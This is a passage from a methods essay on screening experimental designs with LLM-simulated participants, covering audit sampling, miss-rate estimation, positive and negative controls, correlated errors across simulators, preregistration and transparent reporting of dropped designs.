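A single audit is therefore a weak check. It finds nothing 70% of the time, even though this screen dropped half of the designs that work. Over ten such studies, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.70¹⁰, or about 97%.

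Some detections will be false. Ten audits would include about 26 useless designs, each with a 2.5% chance of appearing to reduce reliance significantly. Across the ten audits, the team should expect about 3.2 real detections and 0.65 false ones, so it should retest any design an audit detects before relying on it.

Spreading the same 1,179 people over all 15 dropped designs would give a nearly 60% chance of detecting at least one that works. But it would produce about five times as many false detections, and the team would have to build and get approval for every design. It would also be harder to estimate how many working designs the screen misses, because power would depend heavily on the true effect. With 79 people per design, power would be 37% for an effect of 0.2 and 68% for an effect of 0.3.

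### Estimating the miss rate

The audit picks each dropped design with probability 3/15, or 0.2, so each audited design represents 1/0.2 = 5 dropped ones. The miss rate is the share of all working designs that the screen dropped:

miss rate = weighted audit detections / (weighted audit detections + detections among kept designs)

Suppose that over ten studies, 17 of the 50 kept designs and 4 of the 30 audited designs significantly reduce reliance. The four audit detections count as 20, so the estimated miss rate is 20 / (20 + 17), or 54%. Limited power hides about the same share of working designs in both groups and largely cancels out. False detections don't, because the weighting multiplies those in the audit by five. The team can correct for both in each group before weighting:

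working designs = (detections − 0.025 × designs tested) / (0.80 − 0.025)

This lowers the estimated miss rate to 51%, but with only four audit detections, a 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 73%. Even if none of the 30 audited designs had worked, the team could have ruled out only miss rates above about 40%. It takes many more audits to show that a screen is good than to show that it is bad.

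Design-based supervised learning, a method Hullman and colleagues describe for correcting model-generated data, uses the same kind of weighting. It requires researchers to know the probability of checking each item. A team that audits whichever dropped designs look most promising may find more missed effects, but it can't estimate the miss rate because it has no probabilities to weight by.

The dropped designs don't all need the same chance of being audited. Suppose the 15 dropped designs are ten notices and five interruptions, and the two that work are both interruptions. Auditing two interruptions and one notice then raises the chance of a detection from 30% to 58% with the same number of people. However, each audited interruption now counts as 2.5 designs and the audited notice as 10, so a false positive from that notice would add ten designs to the estimated misses.

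### Controls to run before the screen

Before dropping any designs, the team can identify some of the effects the simulator misses by simulating treatments whose effects in people are already known. A positive control is a treatment that worked in people, preferably in more than one study. If it has no effect in the simulation, the simulator would probably also miss the effects of similar designs.

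A positive control only tests whether the simulator responds to treatments of the same type. A simulator that responds to ten well-known notices may still not respond to any interruption, so the team needs controls for each type of treatment it plans to screen. The controls also have to match the study's outcome and participants. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* recommends behavioural data for claims about what people will do, and data from a particular group for claims about that group. A notice that lowered people's trust ratings is therefore a poor control for a study that counts wrong answers.

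Passing a few controls is weak evidence that a simulator rarely misses effects. A simulator that misses 40% of the effects of a certain type will pass three randomly chosen controls 22% of the time. The team would need six controls for a 95% chance of catching that simulator, and 14 for the same chance of catching one that misses 20%. A new type of treatment may have no controls, in which case the team has to test at least one such design on people or leave that type out of the screen.

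Passing the positive control should also require a minimum effect, because a simulator can respond in the right direction but far too weakly. In one of Shao and colleagues' climate experiments, people who had most underestimated public support tended to raise their estimates most. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral reproduced this pattern, but only 18% to 25% as strongly. A stricter test is to rank the positive control alongside the 20 designs, because the screen would drop a warning with a large known effect if it ranked below the top five.

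The model's training data may also include the control, so failing a well-known control is more informative than passing it. The team's own unpublished results make better controls.

A negative control is a treatment that people don't respond to. It shows whether the simulator produces false effects, which can push effective designs out of the top five. But negative controls can't show whether the simulator misses real effects, since a simulator that responds to nothing passes all of them.

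A non-significant result from a small study doesn't make a good negative control. Under Shao and colleagues' formula, a study that observes a human effect of exactly zero still needs more than about 136 people per condition to rule out effects of 0.2 in either direction, and about 540 to rule out effects of 0.1.

Shao and colleagues also suggest sham messages, which could show whether a simulator responds to what a message means or only to its wording or numbers. For the warning study, a sham could be a notice of the same length about the chatbot's latest update. If it reduces simulated participants' reliance on the chatbot as much as a real warning does, the simulator may be reacting to any notice, whatever it says. People might do the same, so the team needs human data on the sham too.

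The team can also test, without human data, whether the simulator responds to the manipulation at all. It makes the treatment absurdly strong, for example with a notice that says the suggested answer to question 4 is wrong. If simulated participants still submit that answer as often as before, a score of zero for a milder notice is not evidence that the milder notice has no effect on people. For the locked Submit button, the team can try a ten-minute lock. A simulator that passes this test may still not respond to a milder treatment, such as a five-second lock.

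An effect can also disappear when a model scores the answers. In Shao and colleagues' group experiment, GPT-4o counted the facts that simulated groups mentioned, and a research assistant recounted 15 groups by hand. The average difference was 0.07 facts. But among the five groups simulated with Mistral, GPT-4o counted 0.67 facts too many without the chatbot facilitator and 0.50 too few with it. Together, these errors understated the facilitator's effect by 1.17 facts; the effect in people was 2.9 facts. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the example shows why the team should check scoring errors separately in each condition.

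### What several simulators add

A design that scores zero on simulators from three developers seems safer to drop than one that scores zero on a single simulator. How much safer depends on how often the simulators miss the same designs. If two simulators miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the working designs, and their misses correlate at ρ, then:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The formula comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested how often two models accept the same false claim. The study used 15 open models from five families and trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only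 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

These were factual claims rather than simulated people, but the arithmetic also applies to simulators. If two simulators each miss 40% of the working designs, the same drop in correlation would reduce the share that both miss from 25% to 22%. Replacing them with simulators that each miss 30%, while leaving the correlation at 0.36, would reduce that share from 25% to 17%.

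Better models may also make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. Overlapping training data is a likely reason. If little online text describes how people react to a locked button, models from every developer will lack that information.

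The same problem appears in simulated surveys. According to *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), when the best simulator missed the true figure by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Adding a typical second model improved the estimates no more than running the first model twice. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of 37 models for each persona, which reduced the variation between respondents and distorted the relationships among their answers. A team combining simulators should therefore average their estimated effects, not their individual answers.

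However, *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found little agreement among models that simulated security experts, and attributed that agreement to largely independent noise. The overlap between models varies by task, so the team should measure it by counting how often two simulators miss the same positive control.

Disagreement between simulators is more useful than agreement, because it shows without any human data that at least one simulator is wrong. For example, Feroz and Kunst's six models disagreed about whether reframed headlines would backfire among liberals, which would have given a team good reason to test the headlines on Democrats before dropping the reframing. In an audit, the team can give disputed designs a higher chance of selection and adjust the weights to match. Designs that every simulator scores at zero still need some chance of selection,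 because otherwise the team can never find effects that all the simulators miss.

### Fixing the rules and reporting the screen

A team that tries several simulators before settling on one could, even unintentionally, choose the one that favours the designs it already likes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed anchoring and present them as independent confirmation.

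Vaccaro's remedy is a preregistration template, a form that researchers complete and publish before collecting data. It covers the exact model version, settings, full prompts, exclusion rules and decision rules. Researchers also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development, and commit to reporting every model in a planned comparison. For a screen, the team should add the cut-off or number of designs to keep, the controls that the simulator must pass, and each design's chance of being audited. The team should also state what it will do if the audit finds a working design, such as testing every other design of that type.

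Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily keep trying until they get the result they want. Horton and colleagues' objection has some force for designs that pass the screen, since the human study will test them anyway, but much less for dropped designs, where the simulation is the only evidence.

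*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 items that a panel of about 80 experts agreed on, including the exact model version, the prompts, human validation of the model's output, and competing interests. Comparison with other models and the risk that the training data included the study materials are optional because they didn't reach the required two-thirds vote. For a screen, the team should report both. The checklist has no item for conditions that researchers simulated and then dropped.

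The team should therefore list every dropped design with its simulated result and its chance of an audit. Part of such a list, with invented numbers, could look like this:

| Dropped design | Simulated effect (d) | Chance of audit | Human effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit button locked for five seconds | 0.00 | 2 in 5 | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.36) |
| Pop-up that asks for a reason | 0.00 | 2 in 5 | Not tested |
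| Notice in larger type | 0.10 | 1 in 10 | Not tested |
| Notice that names weak subjects | 0.00 | 1 in 10 | 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.17) |

Cummins recommends showing how results vary across reasonable simulator settings. The team could add a column showing the share of settings under which the screen would have dropped each design. If the screen would have dropped a design under only half of the settings, readers should know that the decision was close. A design dropped under every setting could still have an effect that the simulator misses.

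The list should also show how often the model refused to answer in each condition. Refusals are likely to be most common in hazardous conditions, such as one where a chatbot pressures people to reveal their income. If the team scores a refusal as no disclosure, a dangerous condition will look harmless. The team should treat refusals as missing data and send any condition with many refusals to human testing or expert review.

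The team should never report a simulated null result as a human one. "The pop-up had no effect" is a claim about people, and other researchers may cite it as a reason not to test pop-ups. An accurate version is "Simulated participants did not respond to the pop-up, and we did not test it on people." Likewise, if a company simulates 20 ways its chatbot could manipulate users and tests five of them on people, its safety report should describe the other 15 as untested in people.
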